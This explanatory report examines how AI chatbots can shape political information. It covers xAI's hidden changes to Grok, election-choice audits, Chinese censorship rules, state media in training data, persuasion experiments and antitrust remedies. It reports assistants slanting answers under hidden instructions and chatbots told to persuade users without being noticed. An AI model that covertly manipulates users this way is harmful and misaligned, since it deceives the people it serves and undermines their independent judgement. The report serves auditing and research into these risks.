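When American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, people on X were asking Grok about the explosions before Donald Trump announced the capture. An article in The Atlantic, excerpted in beSpacific's *The information war will be fought through chatbots*, warned that chatbot owners such as Elon Musk could now manipulate how events are reported.

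Musk had the opportunity to change what Grok said about the raid, but the known errors came from other companies' assistants. Hours after the raid, ChatGPT told the magazine Wired that it had not happened, and Perplexity suggested that claims of a raid probably came from misinformation. In a small test by Republic World (2026), Grok confirmed the capture and cited several sources.

Wired attributed the errors to training data that ended before the raid. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) disagrees, because ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later by searching the web. The more likely cause is the automated system that decides when a search is worth the cost. Perplexity said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it less computing power. The false denials of a military operation probably came from an attempt to save money, but they looked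 just like censorship, and anyone who controlled such a system and did want to deny an event could offer the same excuse.

A larger audit followed before the US elections in November. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races, three times each. It told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, gives the counts.

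| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Chose a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Preferred party's share of those choices | 97.4% Democratic | 91.7% Republican |
| Preferred party's share of all answers | 75% | 66% |

GPT chose the Democrat even in most heavily Republican districts (57 of 67), and Grok chose the Republican in most heavily Democratic ones (47 of 72). Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers and posts on X in 41 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

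Grok's choices seem to depend heavily on those searches. When the researchers turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Because the test changed both search and the information supplied, it cannot isolate the effect of search. The researchers also found that some of Grok's requests contained extra instructions that the user could not see (Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk*, 2026). Nobody outside the company knows how much those instructions affected Grok's answers.

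OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused the same question. The audit is therefore better evidence about products that other companies build on these models than about the answers most voters received. It also gives a reason not to infer intent from the size of a slant, because GPT's preference was at least as strong as Grok's, although no owner of OpenAI had publicly demanded it.

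### China: rules that bind every domestic assistant

The Chinese government can control an assistant without owning it. According to Mitra and colleagues, a technical document from a national standards committee bars generative AI models in China from producing content that violates "core socialist values". DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, refuses to answer some questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and Taiwanese independence. The rules apply to every Chinese company, so comparing several Chinese assistants gives users little protection from censorship.

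Companies can comply by filtering their own service or by training the model itself. Users abroad who run their own copy of the model avoid the filter but not the trained refusals and official phrases, which are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An auditor can tell the two apart by putting the same questions to the service and to a downloaded copy, because the service's filter cannot cause the copy's refusals.

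Outsiders who download a model's weights can test the model for problems and also retrain it to fix them, which users of a closed model cannot do. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

Audits of censorship also need to count refusals and errors separately. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 political questions and gets 12 of the other 60 wrong. Its error rate is 12 percent of all questions but 20 percent of those it answered. If its developers made it refuse those 12 questions as well, the error rate would fall to zero, but users would learn no more than before. A government may find a plausible false answer more useful than a refusal, because users can infer from a refusal that the subject is sensitive. Google's chatbot has refused questions about Putin, so refusals are not unique to Chinese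 companies.

### State media in other companies' training data

Governments can also affect assistants they do not regulate. Waight and colleagues propose that this happens when a state that controls its press fills the web with free, consistently worded articles and censors critical ones. They suggest that AI companies then train on what is easy to collect, and that models draw most heavily on text in the language of the question.

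They tested this in six studies, five of them about China. In the first, they searched an open collection of training data and found that 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or curated. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites from the training data would leave most of the text in place.

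Companies do not disclose their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it. The researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

In the third study, which further trained Llama-2-13b, articles scripted by the state shifted the model's answers more than other state-controlled articles on the same topics and dates did. The effect was therefore not simply due to training on Chinese news. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China "is a democratic country", whereas the original model had called it autocratic.

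The researchers then tested commercial models. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50 percent, as expected by chance. When the researchers used another model as the judge, the figure was higher for bigger models, at 84 percent for GPT-4o compared with 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5. A fifth study found the same pattern in answers to real users' questions.

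The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, so it is not specific to English.

The international result is only a correlation. People in countries without a free press may write more favourably about their governments for other reasons, such as fear or sincere approval. Nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that was not trained on state media. But the Chinese studies trace each step of the proposed mechanism, and Waight and colleagues repeated three of the six studies with models current in 2026. They think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, and worry that governments will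 now start to seek it.

A company could pass this kind of audit by having its assistant translate every question into English before answering. The answers would then match across languages, but any slant in the English training data would remain.

### The United States: pressure through purchasing

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. The order does not regulate what companies offer the public.

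Supporters can point to a real example from 2024, when Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users showed that it produced historically inaccurate ones, including racially diverse Nazis. Google had apparently wanted more diverse images and applied that preference where it made no sense. A government that relies on AI for research or public services has good reason to refuse a product that puts such preferences ahead of accuracy, and any buyer may set conditions.

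The main objection is that the government decides what counts as neutral. Mitra and colleagues argue that the order uses the language of bias to force the administration's ideology on AI companies. A company might also apply the government's preferences to its public assistant, to avoid maintaining two versions or to stay on good terms with a large customer. Federal contracts would then be a cheap way to capture AI companies, as state advertising was for capturing the media in Hungary.

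One useful test for political pressure is whether the administration treats all slants alike. On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance complained in a speech that the people building AI would push their politics into its answers. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, objects that Vance seemed to make an exception for Musk, the one owner who had been caught doing this. This is limited evidence, because Molloy is an opinion writer who opposes the administration, and a speech is not a contracting decision. The evidence would be stronger if an agency rejected one company's model for a slant it accepted in another's, or if a company changed its public assistant after an official complained.

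### Do assistants favour their makers?

A company may care more about regulation, lawsuits and rivals than about elections. In November 2025, for example, users circulated Grok answers that favoured Musk in improbable contests, including one that he wins "through grit and ingenuity" (Tech Policy Press). Musk said that people had tricked Grok into exaggerating. Grok's answers don't always favour him. The dataset *@GrokSet* (2026) includes a public reply to a user stating that X, under Musk's ownership, had complied with legal demands in Turkey and blocked 126 accounts, including some belonging to the opposition.

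Single answers like these cannot show a general tendency. An audit would have to ask several assistants to rate several companies on the same questions, then calculate

self-favouring = (own assistant's rating of its maker − other assistants' rating of that maker) − (own assistant's rating of rivals − other assistants' rating of those rivals).

Suppose an assistant gives its maker 8 out of 10 and rival companies 7, while other assistants give all of them 6. The result is (8 − 6) − (7 − 6) = 1. Subtracting the second bracket removes the part of the maker's high rating that comes from the assistant rating all companies higher than other assistants do.

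This method would work poorly for questions about regulation. Most AI companies might prefer weak liability laws, so their assistants could all lean the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the bias. Auditors would need an outside standard, such as the range of views among legal scholars.

### What outsiders can detect

Users noticed the crudest changes to Grok within hours. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) offers a way to detect subtler ones. An auditor asks an assistant a fixed set of questions many times, stores the answers, and repeats this later. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor then averages the old lists and the new lists separately and measures how similar the two averages are.

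Answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the auditor also needs to know how much difference to expect by chance. The software pools the old and new answers to each question, divides them at random into two groups and measures the similarity again. It repeats this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random divisions produce groups at least as different as the real ones, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

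Kröger and Barkett tested the method by changing system prompts themselves. In the political test, for example, they told models to let belief in a conspiracy theory guide their answers without mentioning it.

| Hidden change | Models | Changes detected | False alarms when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious slant | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | The same three | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
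| Test with a real Grok system prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

These results are encouraging because the auditor needs no access to the model or its instructions. However, an auditor who tested 100 topics every week at the 5 percent threshold would get about five false alarms a week even if nothing changed. Companies also update their models often, and the test cannot distinguish a political instruction from a routine improvement, so someone still has to read the answers. Nor can it detect a slant that was already present when the auditor began, or one limited to topics, languages or users that the auditor did not include.

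The known cases differ in how much outsiders could learn:

| Case | Who found it | How quickly | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa prompt, May 2025 | Users of X | Within hours | Who made the change and why |
| Rightward prompts, July 2025 | Users and journalists | Within days | Whether the published prompts were complete |
| Searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | Users and programmers | Within days of Grok 4's release | How training produced the habit |
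| Opposite election choices, October 2026 | University-led researchers | Unknown, because nobody knows when they began | The source and effect of Grok's extra instructions |
| State media in training data | Academics | Only after companies had released the models | The companies' actual training data |

### From clumsy cases to subtle ones

The journalist Heather Bryant, quoted by Tech Policy Press, says that people who see how blatantly Musk's company manipulates Grok should not assume that other chatbots are free of less obvious manipulation. She is right that the clumsy cases are no reassurance, because nobody knows what share of attempts outsiders catch. If they had caught five, there would have been about ten in total if they normally caught half, but about a hundred if they normally caught one in twenty. For the same reason, the Grok cases are not evidence that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic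 has done anything similar.

The xAI incidents show that an owner may want to change an assistant's political answers, can do so within days, and may keep trying after a scandal. On 15 July 2025, a week after Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI restored a prompt that permitted "politically incorrect" answers. Public embarrassment forced xAI to fix particular failures but did not stop the owner from steering the assistant.

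Subtler control would probably be harder. A system prompt broad enough to change many answers also had side effects that Musk did not want. Someone who wanted a small, consistent slant on one subject would have to test it across thousands of questions and perhaps retrain the model, which normally involves more employees who could object or leak. Adding a sentence to a prompt requires far fewer people. By xAI's account, the South Africa change bypassed the company's review and reached the public without authorization.

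## Randomised experiments: how far a biased AI system moves opinions

Audits showed that xAI changed Grok's political answers, but not whether the new answers changed anyone's mind. Randomised experiments can measure this because researchers assign people at random to get either a slanted answer or a neutral one. These experiments provide the most direct evidence for the influence step of the threat model, though most last less than half an hour.

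### Biased search rankings

The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson drew attention to this kind of influence in 2015, before AI assistants were common. They ran five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, they concluded that biased search results could shift the preferences of 20 to 80 percent of undecided voters without their knowledge.

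In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) repeated the test on topics other than elections, using data from 2016. The 1,137 participants were Americans without strong views on the topic. Each could spend up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 real web pages. One group saw pages favouring one side ranked first, another saw pages favouring the other side first, and a control group saw the two sides alternate. The number of people who chose the favoured side rose by 25 percent on a question about AI, 31 percent on fracking and 18 percent on whether people are born gay.

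These are relative increases, which makes them sound larger than they are. In the AI experiment, 124 of the 246 people in the two slanted groups chose the favoured side before searching, and 155 did so afterwards:

relative increase = (155 − 124) / 124 = 25 percent

increase as a share of everyone = (155 − 124) / 246 = 12.6 percentage points

That is still a large change for 15 minutes of reading, but the experiment excluded the people whose opinions would have been hardest to change. In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), people who did have strong opinions received biased or balanced results, and 19 percent abandoned the search. In Epstein and Li's slanted AI groups, 38 percent of people noticed the bias, but Epstein and Li cite earlier work in which noticing it did not necessarily protect people.

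In one experiment in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, adding a box with a direct answer above biased search results did not significantly increase the shift in votes, but people clicked on about a fifth fewer results.

Epstein went much further in ProMarket, where he concluded from this work that Google has probably been deciding the outcomes of at least a quarter of the world's national elections. That would require Google's results to have favoured one candidate in each of those elections, enough undecided voters to have searched for the candidates, and those voters to have reacted as people did in the laboratory. The experiments provide evidence only about how voters might react.

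### Assistants that argue for a side

An assistant can answer objections as well as rank pages. The largest study of this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

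A 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points. With an earlier version, a conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tested what makes a model persuasive, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims for accuracy.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
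|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points more | Larger models were more accurate if the researchers had trained them all in the same way |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 points more | Share of accurate claims 12.5 points lower |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 points more | For the newer GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts |
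| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, in models that anyone can download | 2.3 points more | Share of accurate claims 2.2 points lower |

Personal information about the user increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average, although many warnings about AI persuasion assume that tailored messages are its main strength. The number of factual claims seemed to matter much more. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points, though this is a correlation across different prompts.

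The most persuasive models made more false claims, but the false claims do not seem to explain why they were persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up facts, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real ones. A controller could therefore slant an assistant using mostly true statements.

People outside large companies can also use these techniques. The researchers took a small model that can run on a laptop and made it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by having software pick the most persuasive draft replies. A controller's main advantage over other would-be persuaders is that people already come to its assistant with questions.

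Opinions about candidates can be harder to move than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested models that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 people talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

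The American effects may have been smaller because nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump. As Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which might have made them more cautious than users of an ordinary assistant. In all three countries, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although they were instructed to stick to facts.

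### Newer models and real actions

Later studies suggest that newer models are at least as persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from 2025. In one test, conversations with AI raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. But the video lasted at most a minute and a typical conversation had seven turns, so some of the difference may be due to people spending more time on the issue.

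Anthropic's models were the most persuasive and xAI's the least. Instructing GPT-4.1 to use facts made it considerably less persuasive, so Hackenburg's result does not hold for every model. None of the four models in the first experiment refused to argue for its assigned side.

AI can also be more persuasive than skilled debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had helped to choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised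 against it. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it supplies, so a voice assistant that gives short answers could not fully use it.

Changing people's opinions is of little use to a controller if they don't act on them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two studies, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a non-political chat. Supplying facts was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures increased most among those who already did.

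These results suggest that a controller could gain more by urging its supporters to vote than by arguing with its opponents. Auditors who checked only for slanted facts would miss an assistant that reminded only one party's supporters about election day. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, so the result may not apply to joining a protest or disobeying an order.

### Bias that users did not ask for

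In most of these trials, the assistant openly took a side, but the threat model mainly concerns people who ask for information or help without knowing that the assistant is slanted. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this situation with 299 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant talked with a version of GPT-3.5 that either was neutral or had secret instructions to be liberal or conservative.

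In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing a budget among four services. They showed the AI their plan and could then revise it. Democrats who got the conservative version moved an average of 5.7 percent of the budget away from education and 5.5 percent toward veterans. Republicans who got the liberal version moved 5 percent toward education and 6.6 percent away from public safety. The slanted versions mostly used the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as security or fairness.

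In another task, participants learned about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Four-fifths began by asking what the topic was. The slant changed some opinions but not others. The liberal version did not increase support for liberal positions more than the neutral version, because the neutral version had already moved participants from both parties in that direction. An assistant can evidently shift opinions even without instructions to do so.

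Writing assistants can influence people without offering them any information. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that kept suggesting text in favour of one side. Their essays and their answers to a later survey both moved toward that side.

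A larger study by some of the same researchers covered the death penalty, standardised testing and felons' right to vote. More than 2,500 people took part, and those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point on a five-point scale toward the AI's position, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved toward it. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the suggestions had more effect than a list of the same arguments, so reading the arguments cannot fully explain the shift.

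The best evidence on how far a controller can hide a slant comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the service promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in identifying them |
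|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but the hidden version still nearly doubled sales of sponsored books compared with search. After the researchers revealed the experiment's purpose, most people who had preferred their book to a dollar in cash still did. The same technique would probably have a smaller effect in politics, because people may care more about who governs them than about which e-book they get.

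Political slants can also backfire. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a chatbot that stressed economic stability and national strength increased support for defence spending without announcing its aim. But some users whose values conflicted with the chatbot's framing became less supportive.

### Which warnings help

Telling people that an AI system is biased would be an easy safeguard if they could then protect themselves against the bias. The results depend heavily on the information in the warning.

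In the writing study, warnings before or after the task made no difference (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*). When Salvi and colleagues labelled the sponsored books and told people that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5 percent still chose one, which was not significantly fewer than without the labels. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed their personal conflicts with a flattering chatbot. A label about the flattery made them trust the chatbot less, but did not reliably make them less convinced that they were in the right.

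More specific information seems to work better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people were harder to persuade after reading that ChatGPT leaned toward one party. Some participants read that it leaned left and others that it leaned right, so an accusation doesn't have to be true to have this effect. Politicians could use false accusations of bias to make their supporters ignore an accurate assistant.

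The most effective measure was to point out manipulative tactics during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a manipulative chatbot moved people's beliefs by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale, but by only 3.3 points when the screen also showed these disclosures. A controller has no reason to add such a feature to its own slanted assistant, so users would need a tool from an independent company, perhaps built into the browser. This tool would also have to detect when an assistant slants its answers by leaving information out.

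### Why changing a feed may do less

Social media experiments have mostly found smaller effects than the conversation studies. During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta changed what users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feed with a chronological one for about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. After three months, these users had spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes were not measurably different. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for roughly 23,000 Facebook users and also found no clear change in attitudes.

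Experiments on X had different results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved toward conservative positions on some issues, such as the criminal investigations into Trump, but did not change party. People who switched away from it did not move back, partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards.

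That asymmetry could explain part of the difference, because the Facebook study tested only the effect of turning an algorithm off. By then, the algorithm may already have changed whom users followed and what they believed. Critics have also pointed out that Meta took emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the usual one.

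The effect of changing a feed also depends on which content is changed. Neither Facebook experiment pushed users toward a particular party. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) targeted posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. For ten days before the 2024 election, they used a browser extension to show 1,256 X users more or fewer of these posts. Users' feelings toward the other party changed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

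In experiments on persuasive assistants, the assistant addresses one question, and researchers usually ask participants about it minutes later. In feed experiments, researchers look for changes in broad attitudes after weeks of mixed content. An assistant that slanted occasional answers on many subjects might therefore have effects closer to those of a feed than a nine-minute argument.

### Having alternatives and using them

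Users who distrust one assistant can ask another, but an experiment in China suggests that few people look for information just because they can get it. Chen and Yang (2019) gave students at two Beijing universities free access to the uncensored internet and followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Nearly half of those offered access did not use it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites that the government blocked.

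Chen and Yang then encouraged some students to read foreign news by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about it for a few months. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments ended. They learned more about politically sensitive events, became more critical of the government and said they were more willing to act. They passed on only a little of what they learned to their roommates.

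Demand may have been low at first partly because people feared punishment or thought foreign news was not worth the effort. In a democracy, trying a rival assistant is safe and easy, but someone satisfied with an assistant's answers has little reason to compare them with a rival's. The encouragement did change people's habits, though this took money and several months.

### Better-informed users

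The abilities that make assistants persuasive can also make people better informed. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and had not risen again two months later. This effect was more durable than those Hackenburg and Lin measured, perhaps because the assistant responded to each person's own reasons for believing the theory.

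Luettgau and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 2,858 people in Britain and found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. An ordinary assistant may therefore leave many voters no worse informed than they would otherwise be.

These benefits depend on the assistant's instructions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that other researchers have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. Years of accurate answers might also make users more likely to believe a false one when it mattered.

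### From a paid session to a change of government

Most participants in these experiments took part because researchers paid them. Few people would choose to argue about immigration with a chatbot for nine minutes. A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

change in average opinion = share of people who have the conversation × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

If 10 percent of the public discuss an issue with a slanted assistant, each person's opinion moves 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 40 percent of the effect remains on election day, average opinion moves 0.10 × 10 × 0.40 = 0.4 points. If half the public do, it moves 2 points. These are points of agreement, not percentages of the vote, and many people could become slightly less opposed to a candidate without voting for her.

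Years of use could produce larger effects than one session. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, another paper in Epstein's series, reports that opinions shift further when people repeatedly see content with a similar bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and interacting with a biased AI system made their judgements more biased. But neither study followed people through years of ordinary life, where they might notice the bias, lose interest or hear better arguments from friends.

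Rival assistants could cancel out much of each other's effect. Suppose everyone uses one of two assistants, which slant their answers in opposite directions and each move their users' opinions by 10 points. If one has 60 percent of users and the other 40 percent, average opinion moves by 6 − 4 = 2 points. If both slant the same way, it moves by 10. The experiments usually gave each participant a single assistant, so they show little about how people respond to hearing from both. The calculation also leaves out newspapers, television and friends, which would probably reduce the effect further.

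Even a lasting change in public opinion might not change who governs. Lin's American result suggests that well-known candidates are hard to help or harm, and Hungary's voters removed a government that dominated the news. No experiment has tested whether altered answers can win an election, stop an investigation or keep soldiers loyal. Academics could not ethically run such a test by secretly slanting a popular assistant during a real campaign. The company that runs the assistant could give different versions to randomly chosen users and compare what they did next, and it would not have to publish the results.

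## Interoperability, choice screens and data sharing: what happened where they were required

Someone who suspects an AI assistant of bias can switch to another if a good one exists and is easy to reach. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain have ordered or proposed measures that would make switching easier. They designed these measures to help competition, so the evidence is mostly about market shares. It is mainly relevant to reliance, the first step of the threat model.

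### Five remedies and how each would work

Interoperability means that rival services can connect to a platform and work with it on stated terms. On a phone, it could let a rival assistant wake when its user speaks to it, as the built-in assistant does. The other four remedies affect what users can take with them, what they see first and what rivals know.

| Remedy | How it would work | Step it acts on |
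|---|---|---|
| Access to a phone or messaging service | Rival assistants can use the same features, or reach the same users, as the owner's assistant | Reliance |
| Portable user history | People can move their stored conversations and preferences to a rival | Reliance and entrenchment |
| Choice screen | The device asks users to pick a service instead of picking for them | Reliance |
| Ban on exclusive defaults | Phone and browser makers remain free to promote rivals | Reliance |
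| Sharing of search data | Rivals learn what people search for and click on, and so find better pages | Reliance, and control over which pages assistants find |

Interoperability, choice screens and data sharing do not stop a controller from slanting its own assistant's answers. Letting users move their history to another assistant could weaken entrenchment, because an assistant that knows a user well is otherwise hard to leave. Anthropic and Google already offer tools for importing memories from rival assistants, but nobody has published a good measurement of how many people switch because of them.

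### United States v. Google

In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. Google had paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers, and its default contracts covered about half of American searches.

Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment that December. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or its Android operating system. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, divides what he did order into three groups:

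- **Limits on contracts.** Default deals can last only one year, and Google may not tie one of its services to another.
- **Data sharing.** Google must give approved rivals, called qualified competitors, data from its index of the web and on how users search and click.
- **Syndication.** Google must license its search results and text advertisements to these rivals. In the first year they can use Google's results for at most 40 percent of their queries, and the cap is meant to fall over the five-year licence.

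The case began with search but now also covers AI products. Mehta wrote that generative AI "plays a significant role in these remedies", according to the trade publication PYMNTS. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that for six years Google may not sign exclusive distribution contracts for its Gemini app, Search, Chrome or Google Assistant. Rivals do not get Google's ranking models, so they would have to work out how to rank pages themselves.

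Google can still pay to be the default, as long as the contract is not exclusive. Sharma therefore expects the contract limits to achieve little, and notes that the court accepted that no rival could outbid Google. He is more hopeful about data sharing and syndication, though a Google competitor helped fund the report on which he based his article. Soon after the final judgment, Apple agreed to pay for Gemini technology in its assistant, Siri. Siri's users may therefore depend partly on a Google model without seeing Google's name.

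A rival that syndicates Google's results adds a brand to the market but does little for plurality, because Google still decides which pages the rival's users can find. The falling cap on syndication addresses this by forcing rivals to find other sources or build their own.

A technical committee of independent experts oversees the remedies and recommends which companies should qualify. Its members can inspect Google's source code and algorithms under confidentiality rules. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) stresses that enforcement will need technical expertise and robust monitoring.

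A dispute in May 2026 shows how hard it is to keep the dominant company from seeing its rivals' plans. To qualify, a company must submit a plan to invest and compete with Google. Google wanted its outside lawyers to see every plan automatically, while a group of states led by Colorado wanted to keep the plans from anyone connected with Google. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) lets Google see the information behind a recommendation only if Google believes in good faith that it needs this to decide whether to object. Mehta worried that broader access would deter companies from giving the committee information.

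Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend data sharing and syndication during the appeal. It accepted the other remedies for now, including the one-year limit on deals to preload Gemini. The advocacy group Public Knowledge (2026) opposed the suspension, partly because it considered the remedies important for AI. According to the news service MLex (2026), Mehta refused the request on 7 May because sharing was "still months away" and nobody could yet point to concrete harm. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension.

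Google is asking the appeals court to reverse the monopoly finding (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The states are asking it to ban Google from paying for default placement. Without a ban, they say, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. More than two years after Google lost the case, there are no measured results from the data-sharing remedies.

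### The European Union: access to Android and to search data

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on very large platforms without requiring a court to find a monopoly first. It calls these platforms gatekeepers, in a narrower, legal sense of the word. They must let users change defaults easily, offer choice screens for browsers and search engines, and give rivals the same access to their operating systems that their own services have. Google must also share anonymised search data and may not favour its own services in search rankings.

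These duties have applied to Google since March 2024 but have produced little sharing. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes Google's offer of search data as ineffective so far. The Commission opened two proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google had to do, and it issued two binding decisions on 16 July.

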